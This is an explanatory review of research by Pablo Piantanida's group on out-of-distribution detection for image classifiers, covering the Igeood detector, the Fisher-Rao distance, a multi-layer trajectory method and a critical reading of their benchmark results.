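# Pablo Piantanida's research on out-of-distribution detection for image classifiers

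## What out-of-distribution detection is and how it is measured

An image classifier assigns every picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A network trained on ten classes of animals and vehicles will therefore assign a photograph of a house number to one of those ten. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of spotting such inputs before anyone acts on a meaningless label. An input is OOD if it comes from a different distribution than the classifier's training data, and in-distribution if it comes from the same one. A detector computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold to decide whether to flag the input. Post-hoc detectors work with an already trained classifier, without retraining it.

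Hendrycks and Gimpel coined the term "out-of-distribution detection" in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), according to the survey *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). They also demonstrated the difficulty of detection by feeding random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

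Pablo Piantanida came to OOD detection from information theory, the mathematics of measuring and transmitting information. He joined the French engineering school CentraleSupélec in 2007 as an associate professor of network information theory, and co-chaired the 2019 IEEE International Symposium on Information Theory. In a January 2022 talk, *Information-Theoretic Methods in Data Sciences*, he described his research as applying tools from information theory to machine learning. Under the heading "Safety AI", he listed work on misclassification, OOD inputs, and adversarial robustness (resistance to small, deliberate changes to an image that alter the label a classifier gives it).

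Piantanida argues, on a slide titled "Neural Networks Do Not Know When They Are Wrong", that as test images drift away from the training data, accuracy drops and the network's confidence becomes less reliable, so it makes many of the new mistakes with high confidence. His ideal is a system that relies on the model only when the input is close to the training distribution. In his medical example, a program reads photographs of the retina, and the clinic uses its prediction if the confidence is above a threshold and otherwise hands the case to a human. This safeguard fails if the program is just as confident about images unlike any in its training data.

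Three papers cover the OOD part of this programme. *IGEOOD* (Gomes, Alberge and colleagues, 2022) measures distances between probability distributions. *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Dadalto, Colombo and colleagues, 2023) follows an input through the layers of the network. *Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) merges many detectors using their p-values. Eduardo Dadalto, cited here as Gomes for the 2022 paper, is the first author of all three, which came out of Dadalto's doctoral work between November 2020 and March 2024.

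### A test with an unknown alternative

The training images come from a distribution p, and any other images the classifier may receive come from a distribution q. Gomes and colleagues attach a hidden variable Z to each test image, with Z = 0 if the image comes from p and Z = 1 if it comes from q. The detector has to guess Z, often from a single image. *Combine and Conquer* frames the same problem as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the image and its predicted label follow p, and the alternative is that they follow q. The detector uses a score s(x) that is high for familiar inputs. It rejects the null hypothesis and flags x when s(x) ≤ γ, where γ is a chosen threshold.

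The textbook version of this set-up assumes that both distributions are known. In out-of-distribution detection, p is known only through samples and q is unknown.

For example, suppose in-distribution inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation 1, and the detector may flag 5% of them by mistake. If OOD inputs follow the same curve centred on 3, the best rule flags everything above 1.64 and catches 91% of them. If they centre on −3 instead, that rule catches almost none. A rule that splits the 5% evenly between the two tails catches 85% in either case, compared with 91% for a rule designed for that case, and it still misses OOD inputs packed tightly around 0. The best region to flag depends on q, so no single rule is best for every q.

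Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, studied what a detector can learn from in-distribution samples alone. They proved that these samples are not always enough to learn to tell p from q, even if the two distributions never overlap and no image could have come from both. Any finite training sample is compatible with infinitely many pairs of distributions, and a point between two training examples may belong to p in one pair and to q in another. A rule that guards against all these pairs has to flag much of the in-distribution data as OOD. If a fraction α of the test inputs is OOD, no learning rule keeps its expected error below α(1 − α) for every such pair, which is 25% when half the inputs are OOD.

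Detection is easier when there is a gap between the two distributions. Suppose every OOD input lies further than some known distance τ from every in-distribution input. Then a ball of radius τ around each training example contains nothing OOD, so a detector can accept inputs that fall inside any of the balls and flag the rest. With enough examples, the balls cover nearly all of p's probability mass. This formalizes far-OOD detection, in which the OOD inputs do not resemble the training classes. Without a gap, as with near-OOD inputs that closely resemble those classes, the detector needs another assumption, such as that the density of p or q does not change abruptly between nearby points.

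Even then, how many examples are enough may depend on p. Garov and Chaudhuri get one sample size that works for all cases only by also assuming that p fits inside a region of bounded size. They also proved a "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no fixed sample size works for all possible pairs if the collection of pairs is rich enough. They guess that detectors still do reasonably well in practice because real data and the usual benchmarks happen to have convenient properties. If they are right, a benchmark score is evidence about the OOD sets in that benchmark and others like them, but weaker evidence about anything else.

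In experiments, out-of-distribution images have been harder to detect when they resemble the training images. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, tested a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with pictures from TinyImageNet, another collection. Their detector missed 17.3% of the patches cut from those pictures, but 44.3% of the pictures that were shrunk whole, which still showed a complete scene much as a CIFAR photograph does.

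### What can shift

"Different distribution" covers several situations. In the simplest, the images belong to a new class, such as the house number above, and none of the available labels is right. Under covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the images look different. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of dogs receives drawings of them. Under label shift, the images in each class look the same but the class proportions change, so a rare class may become common. This can reduce overall accuracy if the classifier is weak on that class, but no individual image is unusual, so a detector that examines one image at a time has little evidence of the shift. *Combine and Conquer* therefore also includes a version that tests whole windows of inputs.

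Slight blur changes the distribution of the images but may leave every prediction correct. Dadalto and colleagues say that practitioners should care about the shifts that damage performance. The formal test does not distinguish these from harmless shifts, since its null hypothesis is false whenever the distributions differ.

A classifier also makes mistakes on in-distribution images, and detecting those mistakes is a separate task from OOD detection. Hendrycks and Gimpel already treated the two separately. One of their networks mislabelled about 5% of the test images from CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, but a good OOD detector should not flag those images because they were all in-distribution. In his 2022 talk, Piantanida uses a different method for each task, Doctor for errors and Igeood for OOD inputs. A later talk, *Decoding Misclassification Errors through Model Prediction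 Diversity* (2024), covers only errors.

### Scoring a detector

Researchers in this field treat in-distribution inputs as the "positive" class. The true positive rate (TPR) is therefore the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of OOD inputs that it flags. A stricter threshold raises the TNR but lowers the TPR. To compare detectors on equal terms, researchers set each one's threshold so that it accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, then report the share of OOD inputs it flags, called the TNR at 95% TPR. Many papers report the complement, the share of OOD inputs missed, called FPR95.

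Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 images are OOD and that a detector has a TNR of 52% at 95% TPR, roughly the average that Piantanida reported for Igeood when it uses only the network's outputs. The detector catches 52 of the OOD images and misses 48. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 in-distribution images, which is 495 false alarms. Fewer than one in ten of the 547 flagged images are therefore OOD.

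The second common measure, AUROC, does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen in-distribution input gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen OOD input. Suppose three in-distribution images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two OOD images score 0.7 and 0.3. The in-distribution image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%, compared with 50% for random scores.

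Neither number depends on how common OOD inputs are. If 5,000 of the 10,000 images had been OOD, the same detector would have caught 2,600 of them and raised 250 false alarms, so about nine in ten flags would have been correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that AUROC is not ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other, so they also reported a measure that takes the proportions into account. OOD inputs are probably rare in most deployments, so a detector with a good benchmark score can still raise many false alarms for each OOD input it catches.

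### What a detector can read from the network

A classifier turns an image into a label through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called features, from the previous layer's output. The last layer produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. With three classes and logits of 5, 2 and 1, the probabilities are about 94%, 5% and 2%.

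Subtracting 4 from each of these logits gives 1, −2 and −3 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between the logits. If familiar images tend to produce larger logits than unfamiliar ones, a detector that uses only the probabilities cannot use that difference in overall level.

How much of this a detector can use depends on who runs it. Gomes and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

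- **Black-box:** the detector sees only the outputs, as a customer of an online service would.
- **Grey-box:** it still scores the outputs, but it can also compute gradients, which tell it how a small change to the image would alter the score. It can therefore nudge the image before scoring it.
- **White-box:** it reads the features of every layer.

### The standard comparisons

New detectors are expected to outperform a handful of older ones. The oldest is the maximum softmax probability of Hendrycks and Gimpel, which flags an image when the probability of the predicted class is low. Confidence on OOD images is often high, as with the random noise, but it tends to be lower than on familiar images, and the threshold relies only on that difference.

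ODIN, Liang and colleagues' detector, starts from the same probability. It divides the logits by a large constant, the temperature, before applying softmax. It also alters the image slightly to raise the score, which tends to rise more for familiar images than for OOD ones. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on TinyImageNet patches, these changes cut the share of OOD images missed from 34.7% to 4.3%.

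In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) computed a score directly from the logits, which keeps the information about their overall level that softmax discards. Their energy score is the negative logarithm of the sum of e raised to each logit, and low energy indicates a familiar image. The two sets of logits above, which have identical probabilities, have energies of about −5.1 and −1.1. In an example from the paper, a CIFAR-10 image and a house number received top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Across all the house numbers, energy missed fewer than maximum softmax probability did (36% against 48%), but its AUROC was about a point lower. Both detectors are still used as baselines, for example in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on images of plant disease.

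The other detectors use information from further inside the network. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the Mahalanobis distance. They computed the average features of each class and measured how far an input lies from the nearest average, giving less weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary a lot. They then took a weighted sum of the results across layers. On one CIFAR-100 test, this method had a TNR of 90.9% at 95% TPR, compared with 45.6% for ODIN.

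The method did not work well on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) measured an average AUROC of 55% for it with a standard network, hardly better than chance. They attributed this to the difficulty of fitting a separate distribution to each of so many classes. They also observed that OOD images often produce a few abnormally large features in the layer just before the logits. ReAct caps those features at a fixed value and then applies another score, usually energy. In the same ImageNet test, this reduced the share of OOD images missed from 58% to 31%. The nearest-neighbour detector makes no assumption about the shape of each class and uses the Euclidean distance between an input's features and those of the closest training examples.

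These figures are not all directly comparable, because some of the detectors have settings to choose. Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's temperature and nudge separately for each OOD dataset, using 1,000 images held out from it, so ODIN was tuned on samples from q. Lee and colleagues objected that such images are often unavailable in practice, and showed that their own method could be tuned without them. The basic energy score has no settings to tune.

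## Igeood: measuring distance between probability distributions

A classifier's softmax output is a probability distribution over the classes, so a detector can compare the output for a new image with the outputs that training images typically produce. Igeood, developed by Gomes and colleagues, makes this comparison using the Fisher-Rao distance, which is the length of the shortest path between two probability distributions within a family of distributions. It applies the distance to the network's inner layers as well as its outputs. *On Closed-Form Expressions for the Fisher–Rao Distance* (2023) lists OOD detection among the distance's many uses, alongside clustering financial returns and classifying brain signals.

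### The Fisher-Rao distance

The length of a path is found by adding up the lengths of the small steps along it. If a step changes a distribution's parameters θ by dθ, its squared length is dθᵀG(θ)dθ, where G is the Fisher information matrix. This matrix measures how strongly the log-probabilities of outcomes respond to changes in the parameters. A step is long if samples from the distributions before and after it are easy to tell apart.

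For a coin that lands heads with probability h, moving h from 0.50 to 0.51 is a step of length 0.020, but moving it from 0.98 to 0.99 is a step of length 0.083. The second change halves the frequency of tails, so it takes far fewer tosses to detect.

Softmax outputs have a simple formula for the shortest path. If a is a list of class probabilities, then the numbers 2√a₁, 2√a₂ and so on are the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 2, because the probabilities sum to 1. In these coordinates, Fisher-Rao length is ordinary length, and the shortest path is an arc along the sphere. Its length is the radius times the angle between the two points:

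d(a, b) = 2 arccos(√(a₁b₁) + √(a₂b₂) + … + √(a_C b_C))

Here C is the number of classes. The distance is 0 when the two outputs are identical and reaches its maximum of π when no class has a positive probability in both outputs.

### Scoring the outputs

Before using the detector, Gomes and colleagues compute a centroid for each class, the output with the smallest average distance to the outputs for that class's training images. Igeood scores a new image by summing the distances from its output to all the centroids. Computing the centroids takes about 1 second for CIFAR-10 and 11 seconds for CIFAR-100 once the training outputs are stored. To check the centroids, the team classified test images by the nearest centroid instead of the highest probability, and accuracy changed by at most 0.02 percentage points.

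Suppose there are three classes and each centroid puts all its probability on its own class. The distance from an output to a centroid is then 2 arccos(√p), where p is the output's probability for that class. If an image's output probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, its distances are 0.284, 2.941 and 2.941, which add up to about 6.17. If all three probabilities are one third, each distance is 1.911 and the total is about 5.73.

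Igeood flags the image with the lower sum. A confident output lies near one centroid and almost as far as possible from all the others, so its distances add up to more than those of an uncertain output, which lies at a middling distance from each. A detector could instead use only the distance to the nearest centroid, and flag images for which it is high (1.91 against 0.28 here). In the paper's tests, averaged over the six combinations of network and training set described below, the sum flagged 51.6% of OOD images at 95% TPR and the nearest distance flagged 48.7%. The choice of distance mattered less at the outputs, where replacing the Fisher-Rao distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between distributions, only reduced the sum's figure to 51.3%.

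An OOD image can also produce probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. It then scores 6.17, the same as a familiar image, so Igeood misses it. In the paper's results, Igeood flagged 99.9% of random noise images for a network trained on CIFAR-10, but 0.0% for a network of the same design trained on CIFAR-100. Flagging images at random would have caught 5%.

Because the score depends only on the probabilities, it also ignores the overall level of the logits, which the energy score uses.

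Like ODIN, Igeood divides the logits by a temperature before applying softmax, which makes differences among very confident outputs easier to see. For example, logits of (20, 0, 0) and (10, 0, 0) both give a top probability above 99.9%, but with a temperature of 5, the top probabilities are 96% and 79%. Gomes and colleagues found that Igeood usually worked best with temperatures between 1 and 6, whereas ODIN usually worked best with 1,000. With grey-box access, Igeood also slightly changes the image in the direction that raises its score. ODIN gained more from this step and outperformed Igeood in a few tests by less than one percentage point.

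### Scoring the layers

With white-box access, Igeood applies the same distance to the features of several layers. For each layer, Gomes and colleagues compute the average of every feature over each class's training images, and one standard deviation per feature that all classes share. They use these to model each class as a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) with a diagonal covariance matrix, which ignores correlations between features. They treat the test image as another Gaussian, centred on its own features and with the same standard deviations. The layer's score is the distance to the nearest class, because summing over classes did not help for this score.

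One reason for ignoring correlations is that mathematicians have no general formula for the Fisher-Rao distance between Gaussians with arbitrary covariances. Another is that inverting a covariance matrix can magnify small estimation errors. The condition number indicates by how much, and for the first layer of one network it was about 28 billion for the full matrix and 1,000 for the diagonal one. The diagonal matrix did not solve the problem in the last block of layers, where both condition numbers exceeded 10²⁰. The features there also fitted a bell curve less well than those of earlier layers, and the paper suggests that a richer model might work better for them.

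Suppose a feature of the test image differs by Δ from the class average, and the standard deviation is σ. Since both Gaussians have the same σ, the distance for that feature simplifies to

2√2 arcsinh(Δ / (2√2 σ))

The arcsinh function is nearly linear for small values but grows only logarithmically for large ones, so the distance compresses large standardised deviations. A deviation of 1σ gives a distance of 0.98, and a deviation of 10σ gives 5.59.

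The distance is compressed because the path can pass through wider bell curves, which overlap more and are harder to tell apart. If every distribution along the path had to keep the same σ, the Fisher-Rao distance would be exactly 1 or 10, equal to the Mahalanobis distance.

Compression can change which of two images is further away, but only when a layer has more than one feature, because Igeood squares the features' distances, adds them and takes the square root. For example, one image might have one feature 10σ from the average and 99 exactly at the average, while another has all 100 features 1σ away. A standardised distance without compression is 10 for both, but the layer version of Igeood gives 5.59 for the first and 9.80 for the second. This may be a disadvantage for OOD images like those Sun and colleagues described, in which a few features are abnormally large.

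Igeood's final white-box score is a weighted sum of the output score and the layer scores. Gomes and colleagues use logistic regression to choose the weights that best separate images labelled as in-distribution from a second labelled group, which has to stand in for OOD images.

### Telling distributions apart by variance

The paper motivates the Fisher-Rao distance with an example in which OOD data are more spread out than in-distribution data. The Mahalanobis distance always scales by the in-distribution standard deviation, so it doesn't reflect this difference, but the Fisher-Rao distance does. Two bell curves with the same centre, one three times as wide as the other, have a Fisher-Rao distance of √2 × ln 3 ≈ 1.55, while the Mahalanobis distance between their centres is 0.

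A single test image, however, provides only one value for each feature, which is not enough to estimate a standard deviation. The basic layer version therefore assigns the training data's standard deviations to every test image, which removes the advantage in the example. Gomes and colleagues say that using that advantage requires standard deviations estimated from OOD data or a substitute, such as synthetic images, a different dataset, or adversarial images.

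Their extended version, Igeood+, makes such an estimate by computing the mean and standard deviation of each feature in each layer over a sample of OOD images. It then adds a second score per layer, the distance from the test image to the resulting OOD Gaussian. The logistic regression can thus use closeness to known OOD images as well as distance from the training classes.

As published, Igeood+ gives every test image the training data's standard deviations instead of measuring the image's own spread, so the difference in width between the image's Gaussian and the OOD Gaussian is always the same. Scores differ between images only because their features lie in different places. The extra information in Igeood+ is mainly about where OOD images tend to lie, and comparing variances helps less than the motivating example suggests.

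### Benchmark results

Gomes and colleagues tested two network designs, DenseNet and ResNet-34, each trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of house-number images. For each of these six combinations, they averaged the TNR at 95% TPR over eight OOD datasets, including scenes, textures, letters, random noise and the small-image datasets the network had not trained on.

When the detectors had access only to the outputs, maximum softmax probability caught an average of 44.9% of OOD images across all six combinations, compared with 50.3% for ODIN without its nudge, 51.1% for energy and 51.6% for Igeood. Igeood's half-point lead over energy is much smaller than the differences between training sets. On CIFAR-100, Igeood caught only 20.7% of OOD images with DenseNet and 16.4% with ResNet, and the other detectors did about as badly.

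The layers helped much more. The table compares the white-box versions with the Mahalanobis detector, first when both methods could use 1,000 images from the OOD test dataset and then when they used adversarial images instead. The figures are TNR at 95% TPR.

| Network and training set | Mahalanobis, OOD images | Igeood+, OOD images | Mahalanobis, adversarial images | Igeood, adversarial images |
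|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 76.6% | 92.6% | 75.9% | 77.9% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 67.2% | 90.2% | 60.4% | 70.9% |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 93.3% | 98.0% | 93.7% | 92.2% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 82.5% | 91.6% | 78.6% | 77.3% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 70.4% | 86.4% | 57.4% | 65.1% |
| ResNet, SVHN | 96.8% | 98.9% | 96.3% | 93.6% |
| Average | 81.1% | 92.9% | 77.0% | 79.5% |

With OOD images available, Igeood+ was ahead in all six cases, by 11.8 points on average. With adversarial images, the basic version of Igeood led by 2.5 points on average, but Mahalanobis was ahead in three of the six cases. Igeood's average lead came mostly from the two networks trained on CIFAR-100.

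The larger lead does not show that the Fisher-Rao distance is better by that amount. Mahalanobis used the 1,000 OOD images only to choose its settings and how to weight its layers. Igeood+ also used them to estimate the OOD Gaussians, and it included a score computed from the outputs, which Mahalanobis did not have. A fairer test of the distance would give a Mahalanobis detector the same extra scores.

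Mahalanobis is also an inconsistent baseline. It did poorly on ImageNet in Sun and colleagues' tests, and Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *Dissecting Mahalanobis*, found that detectors of this kind work with some pretrained models and fail with others. A lead over it on small images may therefore not hold for other networks.

### Does Igeood need OOD images?

According to the abstract of the Igeood paper, the method "does not require OOD samples" but can benefit from them. The formulas do not require them, since a user can compute the centroids from training images, fix the temperature at 1 and set the threshold so that 95% of in-distribution images pass. The basic layer scores also need only training images, and the user could weight them equally.

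For the published results of the version that uses only outputs, Gomes and colleagues instead chose the temperature that detected the most images from iSUN, a set of 8,925 natural scenes. They kept iSUN out of the final test and tuned the competing detectors on it in the same way, which makes the comparison fairer than tuning each detector on its own test set would. But iSUN is still a sample of OOD images, and two of the test datasets, LSUN and Places365, also consist of scenes.

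They also tuned on each of nine datasets in turn to check how much this choice mattered. Igeood's average TNR ranged from 63% to 72%. The competing detectors behaved consistently across the tuning sets, so their ranking may not depend much on iSUN. But the nine-point range matters to someone deploying Igeood, because it is far larger than Igeood's half-point lead over energy.

The white-box result of 92.9% depends much more on OOD images. Gomes and colleagues tuned on 1,000 images from the OOD test dataset and evaluated on the rest. To match this procedure, a clinic that wants to detect unfamiliar retina photographs would need 1,000 of them in advance. Lee and colleagues' objection to ODIN's tuning applies here too.

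The adversarial experiment is closest to the abstract's claim because it requires no collected OOD images. Gomes and colleagues instead used in-distribution images altered in the direction that most increased the network's error. On CIFAR-10, the alterations reduced DenseNet's accuracy from 95.2% to 19.5%. The procedure assumes that weights that separate ordinary images from adversarial ones will also work for OOD images. Igeood averaged 79.5% in this experiment, which is the fairest white-box figure for a user who has no OOD images.

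### Later tests

Piantanida's team later used Igeood as a comparison method on ImageNet, and its rank varied. In their 2023 paper on following an input through the layers, it had the highest average TNR at 95% TPR, 58.8%, with ViT-B-16, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. In *Combine and Conquer*, it ranked sixth of 14 single detectors with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with an AUROC of 84.7%. The two results use different networks and measures, so they do not show a decline. Dadalto and colleagues classify Igeood as a detector that uses both features and logits, although its black-box version needs only logits.

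In *Fisher-Rao Sensitivity for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks*, Nguyen, Bertrand and colleagues (2026) use the same geometry to measure how much the output for an image would change if the network's weights changed slightly. Igeood instead measures the distance between that output and a set of reference outputs. They find that this sensitivity to the weights is higher for OOD images. A plausible reason is that training settles the weights at values where predictions on familiar images are stable, and nothing ensures the same stability on unfamiliar images.

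They measure the sensitivity by the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. For the weights of the last layer, the trace equals

‖f‖² × (1 − p₁² − p₂² − … − p_C²)

where ‖f‖ is the length of the feature vector entering that layer and the p's are the class probabilities. The first factor measures the size of the features and the second measures the uncertainty of the output. For the probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the second factor is about 0.039, and for equal thirds it is 0.667. With features of the same size, the uncertain image is therefore about 17 times as sensitive.

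An image that the classifier confidently misclassifies can still escape detection, because its low uncertainty lowers the whole product. Its feature vector would have to be about four times as long to compensate. Nguyen and colleagues discuss the limits of the product and replace it with a sum of separate terms, so that one weak signal no longer suppresses another.

Papernotes' *Fisher-Rao Sensitivity for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks*, a machine-written summary of Nguyen and colleagues' paper, lists AUROC scores for ViT-B-16 on four OOD datasets. The averages are 93.6% for the sum, 92.3% for energy, 91.8% for Igeood and 90.2% for the product. If the summary is accurate, local sensitivity alone did not beat Igeood's distances, and the improvement came from how Nguyen and colleagues combined the signals. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*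 (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern, with larger local curvature on OOD inputs.

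## Following an input through the layers of the network

Igeood's white-box score relies on stand-in OOD images to weight the network's layers. In their 2023 paper, Dadalto and colleagues merge the scores of all the layers without such images. They treat an input's sequence of scores, called the layer trajectory, as a single curve and compare it with the average curve of the training images.

Fitted layer weights are a problem because they suit the OOD images used to fit them. In *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) fitted weights to each of several OOD datasets and got very different results. Early layers received the most weight for some tissue images, middle layers for some endoscopy images and late layers for ImageNet. Even two near-OOD sets for ImageNet led to different weights. A Mahalanobis detector with fitted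 layer weights averaged an AUROC of 98.4% on their medical benchmarks but 54.4% on ImageNet.

### From layer scores to a curve

Functional data analysis is a branch of statistics that treats a series of measurements as one curve. A child's height at successive ages, for example, forms a growth curve. The curve can be unusual in magnitude, if the child is short at every age, or in shape, if growth stops too early. Dadalto and colleagues observed both kinds of anomaly in the trajectories of OOD images.

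Their method has five steps:

1. For each layer and each class, average the features of the training images. The logits count as the last layer.
2. Project the test image's features onto each class average. The projection is the length of the feature vector times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The layer's score is the average of these projections, weighted by the softmax probabilities of the classes.
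3. Divide each layer's score by the highest score that any training image reached at that layer.
4. Average the rescaled curves of the training images to get one reference curve for all classes.
5. Multiply the test curve by the reference curve at each layer and add up the products. Flag the image if this sum, the inner product, is low.

Suppose a feature vector has length 10, its cosines with two class averages are 0.8 and 0.3, and the classifier gives those classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The projections are 8 and 3, so the layer's score is 7.5. If the highest training score at that layer is 12.5, the curve has a value of 0.6 there.

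Suppose the reference curve for a three-layer network is (0.6, 0.7, 0.8). An image with exactly this curve scores 0.36 + 0.49 + 0.64 = 1.49, and an image with the lower curve (0.4, 0.5, 0.5) scores 0.99. With a threshold of 1.2, the detector would flag only the second image.

All the quantities in these steps come from the training data, and the method needs no covariance matrices. In the paper's timings, it added 15% to the running time of ResNet-50 but more than doubled that of ViT-B-16, as Mahalanobis did.

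### Does the order of the layers matter?

Dadalto and colleagues argue that earlier ways of merging layers "overlook the sequential nature" of the problem. However, their own score does not use the order of the layers either. It is a weighted sum of the layer scores, with fixed weights taken from the reference curve, so shuffling the layers of the input's curve and the reference curve in the same way leaves it unchanged.

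In a weighted sum, a high value at one layer can also cancel a low value at another. With the reference above, the curve (1.2, 0.3, 0.7) scores 0.72 + 0.21 + 0.56 = 1.49, the same as the reference. Its first value is 20% higher than any training image reached, and its second is less than half the average, but the detector treats the image as typical. It would also accept a curve that is far too high at every layer, because it flags only low sums.

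The paper states in a remark that the method is equivalent to a linear model on the list of layer scores, and is a special case of the functional linear model, which works with whole curves, for example by integrating the product of a curve and a weight function. According to the remark, the sum and the integral are equivalent for curves made of straight segments, but the two can rank images differently. Integrating over the segments gives 0.99 for the reference curve and 0.86 for (1.2, 0.3, 0.7), because neighbouring layers then interact. The paper also suggests smoothing the curves when they include every convolutional layer, since those curves are noisy, and this too would make the order of the layers matter.

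Later work gives clearer evidence that an image's features at different layers are related than that the order of the layers matters. In *Representation Trajectories Matters*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict an image's features at one layer from those at the layer before, and treated large prediction errors as a sign that the input was OOD. Separately, they found that predictions were worse in all 16 cases when they paired a layer with the previous layer of a different image, so an image's layers carry information about each other. But their method performed consistently when they rearranged the layers in a fixed order, and predicting backwards was easier than predicting forwards. They note that the rearrangement test cannot show whether an ordered method would beat one that received the same layers as an unordered set.

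### Comparing ways to merge layers

The weights might explain the results if the order does not. Dadalto and colleagues compared several ways of merging the same layer scores on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. None of these methods used OOD images. The inner product had an average TNR of 68.6% at 95% TPR, compared with 65.3% for the penultimate layer's score alone.

The standard anomaly detectors did worse than that single layer. A one-class SVM, which learns a boundary around the training curves, reached 60.8%, and the Euclidean distance from the average curve reached 60.4%. An isolation forest, which flags points that a few random splits can separate from the rest, reached 56.1%, and the Mahalanobis distance reached 40.3%.

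The paper's hypothesis is that these methods fail because the scores of successive layers depend on each other. The Mahalanobis result does not fit this well, since that distance accounts for correlations between layers and still came last, while the inner product ignores them and came first. Another possible reason is that the standard methods flag unusually high curves as well as unusually low ones, whereas the inner product flags only low ones, and OOD images in the paper's plots tend to score low.

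The gain over the penultimate layer averaged 3.3 points but varied widely between datasets. On Textures, a collection of patterns and surfaces, merging the layers raised the TNR from 68.8% to 88.3%. On iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, it lowered the TNR from 78.9% to 65.7%. Early layers respond to simple visual patterns, so they may help with textures but add noise when the OOD images are ordinary photographs of unfamiliar species.

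### Benchmark results

The main experiments compared the trajectory method with twelve competing detectors, using five networks trained on ImageNet and four OOD datasets: iNaturalist, Textures, and the scene datasets SUN and Places365. The table gives the average TNR at 95% TPR for the trajectory method and the best competing detector on each network. DICE, one of the competing detectors, removes the less important weights of the last layer before computing the energy score.

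| Network | Trajectory method | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 74.5% | 67.8% (ReAct) |
| DenseNet-121 | 69.2% | 60.1% (DICE) |
| BiT-S-101 | 63.1% | 47.9% (Igeood) |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 50.3% | 30.2% (largest logit) |
| ViT-B-16 | 44.7% | 58.8% (Igeood) |

The method led on all four convolutional networks. On ResNet-50, its AUROC was 94.5%, against 93.0% for ReAct. The paper's text reports larger gains of 16 points on DenseNet-121 and 18.9 on BiT-S-101 because it compares the method with ReAct and GradNorm instead of the best rival. The margin on BiT-S-101 is also less certain because DICE and another rival, ViM, have identical results in every column, probably because of a copying error.

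The method did worse than several simpler detectors on ViT-B-16, a transformer. Replacing the projections with Mahalanobis distances at each layer raised the method's TNR from 44.7% to 56.1%, with most of the gain on Textures and iNaturalist. Performance therefore depends on how each layer is scored as well as how the scores are merged.

Dadalto and colleagues found that ReAct's activation clipping helped their method on convolutional networks and hurt it on transformers. A user therefore has to decide whether to clip, although the paper presents the method as free of tuning. Clipping may explain why DenseNet-121's TNR on iNaturalist is 80.4% in the main results but 65.7% in the comparison of merging rules.

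On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18, the method's average AUROC was 96.8%, compared with 94.4% for ReAct. It gained most on far-OOD images, such as house numbers (99.0% against 94.6%). On near-OOD images from CIFAR-100, it scored 89.4%, slightly below both ReAct and the nearest-neighbour detector. De la Jara and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added their trajectory score to a strong detector that used only the final features. The share of far-OOD images it missed fell from 24.8% to 19.2%, but the share of near-OOD images fell only from 42.9% to 40.8%. They attribute this to the way the network tends to assign a near-OOD image to a plausible class with confidence, so that the image follows that class's usual path through the layers.

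### Textures that are not really OOD

The ResNet-50 result depends heavily on one dataset, Textures, where the trajectory method detected 83.2% of images and ReAct detected 48.7%. Averaged over the other three datasets, ReAct detected 74.2% and the trajectory method 71.6%.

Some of the images in Textures also show ImageNet classes. Textures has a "honeycombed" category, for example, and ImageNet has a "honeycomb" class. The "striped" and "cobwebbed" images overlap with ImageNet's zebra, tiger and spider web classes. Dadalto and colleagues kept these images so they could compare their results with earlier papers, then looked at the overlapping categories separately. The energy score classified 108 of the honeycombed images as in-distribution, while the trajectory method classified 20 that way.

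The benchmark counts all of these as errors, but some of the 20 images show real honeycombs, so accepting them is reasonable. Most images in the honeycombed category show artificial patterns, and for those the lower count is an improvement. Flawed test sets can change measured error a great deal. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) reports that cleaning 11 OOD datasets reduced the average share of OOD images missed from 22.6% to 12.2%.

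### Why rankings change with the network

The other methods' results varied between networks even more than the trajectory method's. ReAct's TNR was 67.8% on ResNet-50, 32.0% on ViT-B-16 and 18.1% on BiT-S-101. Mahalanobis did better on ViT-B-16, with a TNR of 52.1%, than on ResNet-50, where it was 16.6%.

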